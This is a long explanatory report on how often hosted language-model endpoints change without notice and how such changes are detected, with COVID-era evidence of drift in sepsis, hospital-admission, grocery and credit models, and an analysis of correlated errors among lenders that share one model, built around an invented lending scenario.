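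Other long-running measurements show modest shifts and occasional jumps. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% to 48.20% between March and April 2023, though Chen and colleagues describe most of *ChatLog*'s shifts on common benchmarks as below 5%. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) had models predict an electrical property of materials repeatedly over 18 months. Their average error varied by up to 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The 43% variation followed an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. These percentages measure changes in the size of the error, so they don't translate into a share of wrong loan decisions.

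Lenders that request an alias face larger shifts than lenders that pin a version. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed. The name is an alias, as "latest" implies, so the reversal is not evidence about pinned models.

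### One letter, every hour

Repeating an exam often enough to catch a change is expensive. A project called DailyBench ran a set of tests on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way by ignoring whether answers are right and looking only at the probabilities behind the first token. The method works as follows:

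1. Send the endpoint a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0.61 becomes about −0.5 and 0.08 about −2.5. Providers that offer this feature return between 5 and 20 tokens.
2. Repeat the request several times and average the values for each token. The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the server handles each request together with others and the mix affects the arithmetic. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest value in that list.
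3. Do the same at a later date.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the earlier and later averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.

With *n* tokens, earlier averages *a* and later averages *b*, the test statistic is:

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 on Monday and −0.6, −1.3 and −2.8 on Friday. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so *S* is 0.2.

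A permutation test then checks whether 0.2 is more than ordinary fluctuation. The software pools Monday's and Friday's responses, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates *S*, repeating this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the day a response arrived shouldn't matter, and many shuffles will give an *S* of at least 0.2. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 do, the *p*-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

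Chauvin and colleagues' method, which uses log probabilities, can monitor one endpoint hourly for $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They estimate that asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour instead would cost $332. In laboratory tests on five small open models, the method usually detected even a single step of fine-tuning. Its main drawback is that many endpoints don't reveal log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, only 23% of the endpoints that answered revealed them.

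### What hourly tracking found

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They started tracking endpoints at different times, so they measured total monitoring time in endpoint-years (one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each, is one endpoint-year). Over 42.8 endpoint-years they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

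| Provider | Yearly rate per endpoint | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

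No provider confirmed any particular change, so the changes remain suspected. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

The alarm rule compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and recorded a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule keeps false alarms rare but misses many of the subtle changes that the method can detect in the laboratory, so 0.86 is better read as a rate of fairly large changes.

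Most of the companies in the table host other people's models. In 34 of the 37 cases the model had open weights, which anyone can download and run, so the average may not apply to banks that rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What OpenAI's zero allows

The true rate could be above zero even though the count was zero. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per endpoint-year, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is *e* to the power of −6.9*r*. This chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 0.43, half the average for all providers. Higher rates are therefore hard to reconcile with the data.

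The calculation assumes that the 19 endpoints change independently, which is almost certainly false because they belong to one company and probably share hardware, software and release procedures. In the extreme case, every change would affect all 19 at once. Watching them all would then reveal no more than watching one for the average of 0.36 years, and the upper bound would be about 8 changes a year. The real bound lies between 0.43 and 8, probably nearer 0.43 if most changes affect one model at a time.

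The results again differ by access route. Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells OpenAI's models, had two suspected changes in only 1.6 endpoint-years, at least one of them on GPT-4o. Two changes are too few to show that Azure is less stable, but the author has no reason to assume that a lender buying through Azure would share OpenAI's clean record.

### Methods that need only the text

Claude's answers, and those of many other models, come without log probabilities. Other methods work from the text alone.

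Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from an endpoint, and the same number from a reference copy of the model. They compare replies character by character to test whether two replies from different sources differ more than two from the same source. In simulations, the test's typical detection rate for distortions such as quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money) was about 77%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The count was taken at one moment, so it doesn't give a rate of change. Closed models have no published weights, so their customers would have to use replies they had saved earlier for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on services that resell access to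 models, warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

A cheaper method, called B3IT, uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, most prompts get the same first token every time, but on these few the endpoint sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing in the replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these prompts border inputs. They find them by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. About three-quarters of the endpoints they searched had at least one border input.

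They then checked 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight changed and stayed changed. Over 3.3 endpoint-years, that is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, though so few events would also fit a true rate anywhere from 1 to 5. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size. A lender that relied on the model's name instead of reading the changelog would have missed this change.

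*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each endpoint 800 short requests and converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system compares the result, called a fingerprint, with the endpoint's earlier ones. When the researchers deliberately changed a test endpoint's model, software or numerical precision, the system raised an alarm at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

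In November 2025, researchers tracked an open model, Kimi K2, at several companies. They detected no change at Moonshot, which created the model, but nearly every check at DeepInfra set off an alarm. It is hard to assign a rate of change to an endpoint that keeps switching between configurations like this. The following month, an alarm at another host, Parasail, proved correct when the company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. This is one of the few cases in which a provider has explained a change that outsiders detected.

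| Method | Access needed | Cost | Found in live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year, hourly | 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies, plus published weights or older replies | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year, hourly | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| B3IT | Replies at the lowest temperature | $0.52 a year, hourly, on the cheap endpoints; $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |
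| Behavioural fingerprints | Replies | 800 short requests per check | One host of Kimi K2 unstable, its creator stable |

### Labels that change all the time

OpenAI attaches a label called system_fingerprint to some responses, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether a deployer could use this label to confirm that a model had stayed the same. They sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026 and collected 69,600 labels. The number of distinct labels per name ranged from 37 for a pinned version of GPT-4o to 223 for the alias gpt-4.1. No label accounted for more than 19% of any name's responses.

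The number of labels is not a reliable count of changes, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the label covers, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure whether the answers differed. Log probability tracking followed one of the same pinned versions, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and detected no change, but this version returned 129 labels in spring 2026. The comparison is loose because the periods differ, but it suggests that OpenAI's servers run in many configurations that give nearly the same outputs. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

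The labels are another reason to doubt independence. The alias gpt-4o and the pinned August 2024 version shared 121 labels, as one would expect if the alias pointed to that version. Tracking both names therefore partly counts the same thing twice.

### The gap at Anthropic and Google

None of the 189 endpoints came from Anthropic or Google, so the best available base rate does not cover two of the three most popular suppliers in the Cambridge survey. Other evidence on Anthropic is indirect, and there is even less on Google's Gemini models.

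*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the length of answers to check whether supposedly frozen versions stayed the same. After adjusting for the length and language of the questions, Claude 3 Opus's answers became 3.2% shorter each month over 5.4 months, or about 16% shorter in total. Answer length was stable for Claude 2.1 and, over 13 months, for an early version of GPT-4, but a later GPT-4 version's answers shrank by 4.0% a month. A changing mix of questions could explain part of these trends. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, and all these models are now old.

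More recently, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found an apparent substitution in Anthropic's chat interface. On most days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but during one stretch it said August 2026. Models often get such facts about themselves wrong, so this alone is weak evidence. But its comments were also about 16% longer on the August days, and they returned to their earlier length on the one day in the middle when it said January again. The study infers that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A lender that calls a pinned version through the API is promised that this won't happen, but users of the chat interface have no such promise.

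These observations and the serving faults of August 2025 make a rate of zero at Anthropic implausible, but they don't establish whether the rate is nearer 0.1 or 2 a year.

### A detected change is not a measured loss

These methods detect changes in a model's outputs, but they don't check whether a loan decision is right. A change may be an improvement, as it was for GPT-3.5 on prime numbers. Nobody has measured accuracy before and after the 37 suspected changes, so the share that did harm is unknown.

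The size of a change in a model's outputs is a poor guide to the change in its accuracy. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on a programming test, the distance between their outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Some pairs wrote very different code but scored almost the same, often because both were nearly always wrong.

Harm can also occur without a detectable change. If a fault sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong server, a detector that makes one request an hour would encounter it about once every five days, too rarely to move the daily average much. A fault in the sampler might not show in log probabilities at all if the server calculates them before the faulty step. Border inputs would not detect it any better, because they already return more than one token, and losing the best one just produces the other. The cheapest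 detectors could therefore easily miss the fault that best fits a hidden scenario, so their counts can't serve as an upper limit on how often it happens.

Measuring accuracy directly brings back the problem of noise. *GardenBench* (2026) tested hosted models daily for nine days in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached almost 75% on 26 July, its best result, and fell behind other models again the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. A single good day is weak evidence that the alteration affected the model's score, especially since several other models' scores also swung from day to day.

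*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes comparing two samples from the same unchanged model before comparing samples from different dates, which would also help here. This null test shows how large a difference arises by chance. A study that finds no change should also state how large a change it could have missed. Most earlier studies did neither. Chen and colleagues came closest, by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same survey questions twice. The repeated answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

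### Figures for the scenario

For a pinned endpoint at a large provider, 0.4 to 1 detectable changes a year is a defensible assumption. The lower end is roughly the highest rate consistent with detecting no changes at OpenAI, if its endpoints are independent. The upper end is slightly above the average for all ten providers. OpenAI's true rate may be much lower, but a stress scenario should lean towards the unfavourable side. A lender that uses an alias should add the number of new versions the provider normally releases under that name in a year.

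The share of changes that noticeably reduce accuracy has to be a guess, but one in ten to one in five seems reasonable because providers test their changes and usually intend them to improve the model or save money without harming it. Combined with the rates above, this gives 0.04 to 0.2 harmful changes a year at a given endpoint, or one every 5 to 25 years. That is rare enough to count as a severe scenario but still likely enough to be worth rehearsing. Anthropic's API customers had an episode of this kind in 2025, though misrouting probably reduced accuracy by less than a point for most of them.

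The most defensible range for the size of the loss is 1 to 5 percentage points. It covers GPT-4's 4.2-point loss on the medical exam, and GPT-3.5's 0.8-point loss falls just below it. Larger losses have happened, but the largest came with obvious changes in length or format.

| Assumption | Range | Measured | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable changes per endpoint per year | 0.4 to 1 | 0.86 across ten providers; at most 0.43 at OpenAI if its endpoints are independent | That Anthropic and Google fall in this range |
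| Share of changes that noticeably reduce accuracy | 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 | Nothing | All of it |
| Harmful changes at one endpoint | One every 5 to 25 years | Nothing directly | Follows from the two rows above |
| Loss of accuracy | 1 to 5 points | 0.8 and 4.2 points on an exam, between openly dated versions | That unannounced changes and loan decisions behave similarly |

The invented fall from 95% to 92% is in the middle of the last range. A one-point loss would cause 20 more wrong decisions a day at each lender, or 240 across all twelve. A five-point loss would cause 100 more at each lender, or 1,200 across all twelve.

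If all twelve lenders use the same endpoint, a rate of one change a year means one change that reaches all of them, so the frequency should not be multiplied by twelve. Having more lenders on the endpoint increases the damage but does not make the event more likely. If the lenders buy the same model through three clouds, each cloud can have faults of its own, so at least one lender will be in trouble more often, but all twelve will be in trouble at the same time less often.

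## Adding a shock from outside: what COVID-19 did to models that had not changed

Log probability tracking and similar detectors compare a model with its own earlier outputs. In spring 2020 they would have found nothing wrong with the models that hospitals, grocers and banks relied on, because the patients, shoppers and borrowers had changed while the models had not. Most of those models were much narrower than today's language models and turned a fixed list of recorded facts into a single score, so their record is only a partial guide to a hosted model that reads whole loan files.

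### New kinds of cases, or a changed link

Input shift takes two forms. A model receives facts about a case, *x*, and predicts an outcome, *y*. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) use "data drift" for a change in P(*x*), how often each kind of case turns up, and "concept drift" for a change in P(*y*|*x*), how likely an outcome is given the same facts.

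As an example of data drift, suppose the invented lenders' model is right about 97% of salaried applicants and 87% of self-employed ones. If 80% of applicants are salaried, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 87% = 95%. Then redundancies push many people into freelance work, and half the applicants are now self-employed. Overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 87% = 92%, although the model is as accurate as before on each group.

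In the concept drift example, the mix of applicants stays the same. Each day 200 of a lender's 2,000 applicants have steady jobs in restaurants and hotels, and the model approves them all. A careful underwriter would refuse 10 of them before the government announces a lockdown and 70 afterward. The model still approves all 200, so it makes 60 more wrong decisions a day and its accuracy again falls from 95% to 92%.

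A lender can spot the extra freelancers by counting them. The restaurant workers are harder to spot, because their applications look the same as before and the approval rate doesn't change. Staff who re-check the files against last year's lending rules would find only the usual 10 errors.

### One sepsis model in 24 hospitals

The software company Epic sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original version was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so every hospital that used it applied the same formula.

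Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the sepsis model's scores from four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis, between November 2019 and April 2020. They used the same alert threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

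| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

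Part of the rise came from a 35% drop in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to only 14%. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day, an increase of 43%.

Wong and colleagues measured how often the model raised an alert but not how often its alerts were correct, which they list as a limitation. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections.

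At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts "spurious", a stronger claim than the alert study makes. They say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Neither paper gives accuracy figures, and only the alert study includes data. Karandeep Singh of Michigan co-wrote both.

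This is the closest precedent for one product getting worse at many sites together, although it shows only that the product's behavior changed. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied more. Because the study counts weeks from the first case, it doesn't show that all 24 hospitals changed on the same date.

Epic's newer version varies more between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. It beat the original at all four. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the systems were in effect running different models. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more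 than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Lenders that call the same hosted model are more like the hospitals of 2020, because they all share one set of weights.

### An emergency department where accuracy barely moved

Duckworth and colleagues did measure accuracy. They trained a model on 40,309 emergency department visits at Southampton General Hospital in England to predict on arrival whether a patient would be admitted. They then tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and on 4,726 visits from the lockdown to the end of April. The test was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the model.

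The main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a small but statistically significant loss.

The timing of the decline is more useful to a scenario author. In March, fewer people were walking in, the average patient was older and a larger share needed admission, yet the weekly AUROC showed no detectable fall. The decline became clear only when the researchers examined the whole lockdown period, which had about 850 visits a week. Each invented lender re-checks 210 decisions a week, about a quarter as many.

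Another measure moved the wrong way. Precision, the share of predicted admissions that turned out to be right, went up during the pandemic. An invented example shows how this can happen while a model gets worse:

| Per 1,000 visits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need admission | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged by the model (75%) | 225 | 375 |
| Other patients flagged by mistake | 105 (15%) | 100 (20%) |
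| Precision | 68% | 79% |

The model wrongly flags a larger share of the patients who could go home, but there are fewer such patients, so precision rises. A lender that re-checks only its approvals could be misled in the same way if the average applicant became more creditworthy.

Record-keeping also caused problems. The hospital's system had no "COVID-19" category at first, so staff chose vague ones such as "unwell adult". After the hospital added the category, a model trained before the pandemic could only treat it as missing information.

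### Empty shelves and fast feedback

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a given shop has a given item. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the metric Instacart used to evaluate the model began to fall in mid-March 2020 and dropped from 93% to 61%. People who normally bought toilet paper only occasionally were clearing the shelves.

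The metric was probably the share of ordered items that Instacart's shoppers found, which VentureBeat says dropped by nearly 30% at the beginning of March. If so, some of the fall reflects empty shelves rather than model error, and the 32 points cannot safely be treated as a loss of accuracy. But Instacart confirmed in its own account that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened, because the model needed many new observations before it could adapt.

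The company had those observations within hours, because its shoppers mark every item as found or not found. Engineers retrained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%.

### Banks and the missing defaults

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35%, or about nine banks, said model performance had suffered. The survey classed effects only as small or large, so it gives no figure for lost accuracy. It also doesn't show how many of these banks shared a model, though Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew warn that common models from outside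 suppliers could create systemic risk.

The remaining banks may have had sound models, or they may not have been able to tell yet. Governments and lenders had let many borrowers postpone payments, so people who would otherwise have defaulted weren't recorded as defaulting. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation. That is sound advice, but monitoring defaults continuously doesn't help much while postponed payments are delaying them.

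American credit data show how long a model's errors can take to appear. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021) found that scores rose, mainly because people were using less of their credit card limits, and that households with the lowest scores gained most. According to *The Role of Credit Scores*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, missed card payments began to rise only at the end of 2021, some 21 months after the pandemic began. In the meantime, a borrower with a score of 620 was probably riskier than one with the same score in 2019. A model that still treated scores as it had before the pandemic would have approved more of these borrowers, and its results would have looked excellent for over a year.

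Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, measured the pandemic's effect on models that rank American mortgages by risk. He used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. A model built on data from 2018–19 scored 0.59 on those years, 0.45 on 2020–21 and 0.55 on 2022–23.

It would be natural to blame the fall on old training data, but a model built on the 2020–21 data scored only 0.47 on those same years. Retraining would therefore have recovered very little. The ranking improved to 0.73 when Breeden also gave the 2018–19 model the state of the credit environment in each month, which he had measured afterwards. No lender had that information in March 2020. (Breeden works for a credit analytics firm and is presenting his own method, but the 0.47 comes from a model that doesn't use it.)

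### The same shock, unequal damage

The same shock can harm some models much more than others. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020. Each model gave a short list of possible answers that was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The share of lists that included it fell by more than 70 percentage points on three tasks, by between 8 and 19 points on four, and by 0.1 points on the last.

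Standard tests for input shift raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost no guide to the size of the loss. The models that failed badly relied heavily on a single input. In some cases this input was a transaction number, which is different for every transaction, so those models might have failed even without a pandemic.

### Whether current models are sturdier

Narrow predictive models are still in use and still drift. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained an admissions model on 2016 and 2017 data from a hospital near Perth, Australia, and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. The model's average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in training. But when they added up its predictions to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, the average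 error grew from almost nothing to 7.4 beds a day. Every measure had its largest quarterly deterioration in early 2022, during Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave. Retraining every six months cut the average error to 4.0 beds a day.

The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer matched the real admission rates. This matters to any lender that approves applicants above a fixed score, because the cut-off can be wrong even if the ranking is fine.

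Input shift also affects language models, though the evidence concerns gradual change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, gave two GPT-5.6 models questions based on material from different years. On later material, both models were worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about the news. In a wider test of 19 open models on 12 datasets, the latest year's accuracy predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. The invented lenders should therefore base their 95% on recent decisions, since the figure from their first test may no longer apply.

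A rule change is a form of concept drift, because the question stays the same while the right answer changes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on medical guidelines and found them less accurate on more recent guidelines. Accuracy declined roughly linearly, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. One likely reason is that older advice fills more of the training text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which deals with changes in the law, describes earlier work in which models gave outdated answers for this reason. A lender can't assume that a model knows a rule just because the rule came into force before the training cutoff.

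*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports a "73% average loss" when users' requests change. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small models on one set of real requests, and another language model judged their answers against those of models trained on requests like the ones in the test. The models with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons, which does not mean that their accuracy fell by 73%. Most of the shifts tested were between user groups or regions rather than dates, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model reading loan applications.

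Today's language models have some advantages over the models of 2020. A language model can read "furloughed since April" in a covering letter even if the form has no box for it. A lender can add a paragraph about new payment-holiday rules to its prompt the same afternoon, whereas Instacart had to retrain its model. But someone has to know that the rules have changed and write the paragraph. None of these studies follows a language model through an abrupt shock, so we can only guess how much accuracy it would lose.

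### Putting a shock into the scenario

The pandemic supports a scenario in which many sites change within weeks. The share of patients with sepsis alerts had hardly changed one week after the first COVID-19 case, but had more than doubled by the third week. The pandemic also supports large differences in how long sites wait to learn whether a prediction was right, from hours for a missing grocery item to well over a year for a bad credit card debt. The scenario should give the lenders slow feedback, and perhaps a payment holiday that makes their early results look good.

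The pandemic is a poor model for a hidden input shift because everyone knew that the world had changed. Michigan's nurses and Instacart's engineers had an obvious explanation for what they saw. An author who wants the shift to stay hidden needs a less noticeable cause, such as a large payroll company redesigning its payslips so that one-off bonuses look like regular pay. Every lender that receives those payslips would then overestimate some incomes and have no reason to check.

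A public shock can still hide a model-side fault. Suppose a recession lowers each lender's accuracy by two points in the same week that a fault in the serving stack lowers it by three, and the errors affect different applicants. Accuracy drops from 95% to 90%, and each lender makes 100 more wrong decisions a day. If managers blame the recession and tighten their lending rules, the fault remains and keeps causing 60 errors a day at each lender. If the provider fixes the fault, accuracy recovers only to 93%, and the lenders may conclude that the fix failed. They could separate the two causes by rerunning saved applications from before the recession through the model, because the recession can't have changed those files.

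## Estimating how far errors coincide across deployers

A fault in a shared model or a recession can make all twelve lenders less accurate in the same week, whether or not they are wrong about the same applicants. People use "correlated errors" for both simultaneous drops in accuracy and errors about the same applicants, but a scenario author should estimate the two separately because they do different kinds of harm.

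### The same week or the same applicant

Suppose each lender ran its own model, and each model had a one-in-ten chance of a harmful fault in any year, which is within the range of one every 5 to 25 years. On average, 1.2 of the twelve lenders would have a fault each year, and the chance of six or more having one in the same year would be about 1 in 1,850. If all twelve used one endpoint, the average would still be 1.2, but all twelve would get worse together in one year out of ten, on average, and none would in the other nine.

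An investor who buys loans from all twelve lenders expects the others' ordinary years to make up for one lender's bad year. If all twelve share a fault, none has an ordinary year, so the losses don't average out, even if no borrower applies to more than one lender.

Same-case overlap, the extent to which lenders are wrong about the same person, matters when people apply to more than one lender. Suppose the same 2,000 people apply to all twelve lenders on one day, and the degraded model adds 60 errors at each lender, or 720 in all. With complete overlap, those errors affect 60 people, who each get twelve wrong answers. If each lender's errors fall at random, about 612 people get at least one wrong answer, and most of them get only one. Overlap can also hurt the lenders, since a person they all wrongly approve can take out several loans at once.

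### A formula for the overlap

Take one application and work out the share of lenders that get it wrong. The variance of that share, which measures how much it swings from one application to the next, is:

Variance = *p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

- *p* is the chance that any one lender gets the case wrong.
- *N* is the number of lenders.
- *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two lenders' errors. It is 0 if one lender's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if both always make the same mistakes.

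The formula can be derived by scoring each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0. Each lender's score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of lenders has a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the average score is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*², which simplifies to the expression above. The formula assumes that all lenders have the same error rate and all pairs have the same correlation.

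As more lenders join, the term (1 − *ρ*)/*N* shrinks towards zero, but *ρ* stays the same. With *ρ* at 0.5, twelve lenders reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent lenders would, and adding more lenders could never raise that figure above 2.

For an applicant, the chance that every lender refuses is the more useful number. Suppose the degraded model's 8% error rate applies equally to sound applicants, so each lender wrongly refuses 8% of them. If three lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same sound applicant is 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05%. If their errors coincide fully, the chance is 8%, roughly 156 times as high.

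| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that three lenders all refuse a sound applicant | Independent lenders that twelve are equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.0% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 8.0% | 1 |

The refusal figures assume that all lenders reach the same verdict on a share *ρ* of cases and decide the rest independently, which gives *ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*p*³. Other patterns can produce the same correlation. If applications vary smoothly in difficulty, a *ρ* of 0.5 gives about 3% instead of 4%.

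*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) covers the independent case more generally, with bank loans as one example. If one model misjudges a certain person with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on separate data all misjudge that person with probability *qᵏ*.

### The cause of the fault changes the overlap

Suppose three lenders send identical prompts to the same healthy model, and all three wrongly refuse the same 5% of sound applicants. If new weights raise the error rate to 8%, the verdict on each application changes in the same way for every lender, so all three wrongly refuse the same 8%.

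A sampler that flips one verdict in 30 at random also raises each lender's error rate to 8%, but the flips fall on different applicants at each lender. The share of sound applicants whom all three refuse drops from 5% to 4.5%, because the sampler sometimes approves someone the healthy model would have refused. An applicant refused because of this fault can apply to another lender and will probably be approved.

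The random sampler fault is the easiest to hide, but it spreads its harm across many people. If the scenario's author wants every lender to reject some of the same people, the scenario needs new model weights, or an input shift that makes the same creditworthy applicants look risky to every lender.

Cohen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for training. Some errors depend on the random choices in a training run, so another run on the same data may avoid them. Others come from the data. If the training set happens to contain nobody from a small group of qualified people, every model trained on it may reject that group, and only more data can help.

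### Why sensible lenders choose the same model

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when everyone makes a certain type of decision with the same algorithm. The standard model comes from a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains the model in detail. Two firms choose in random order, and each hires one candidate. Neither firm can see the candidates' true ranking. Each can use its own imperfect ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a public ranking that is more accurate than either firm's own.

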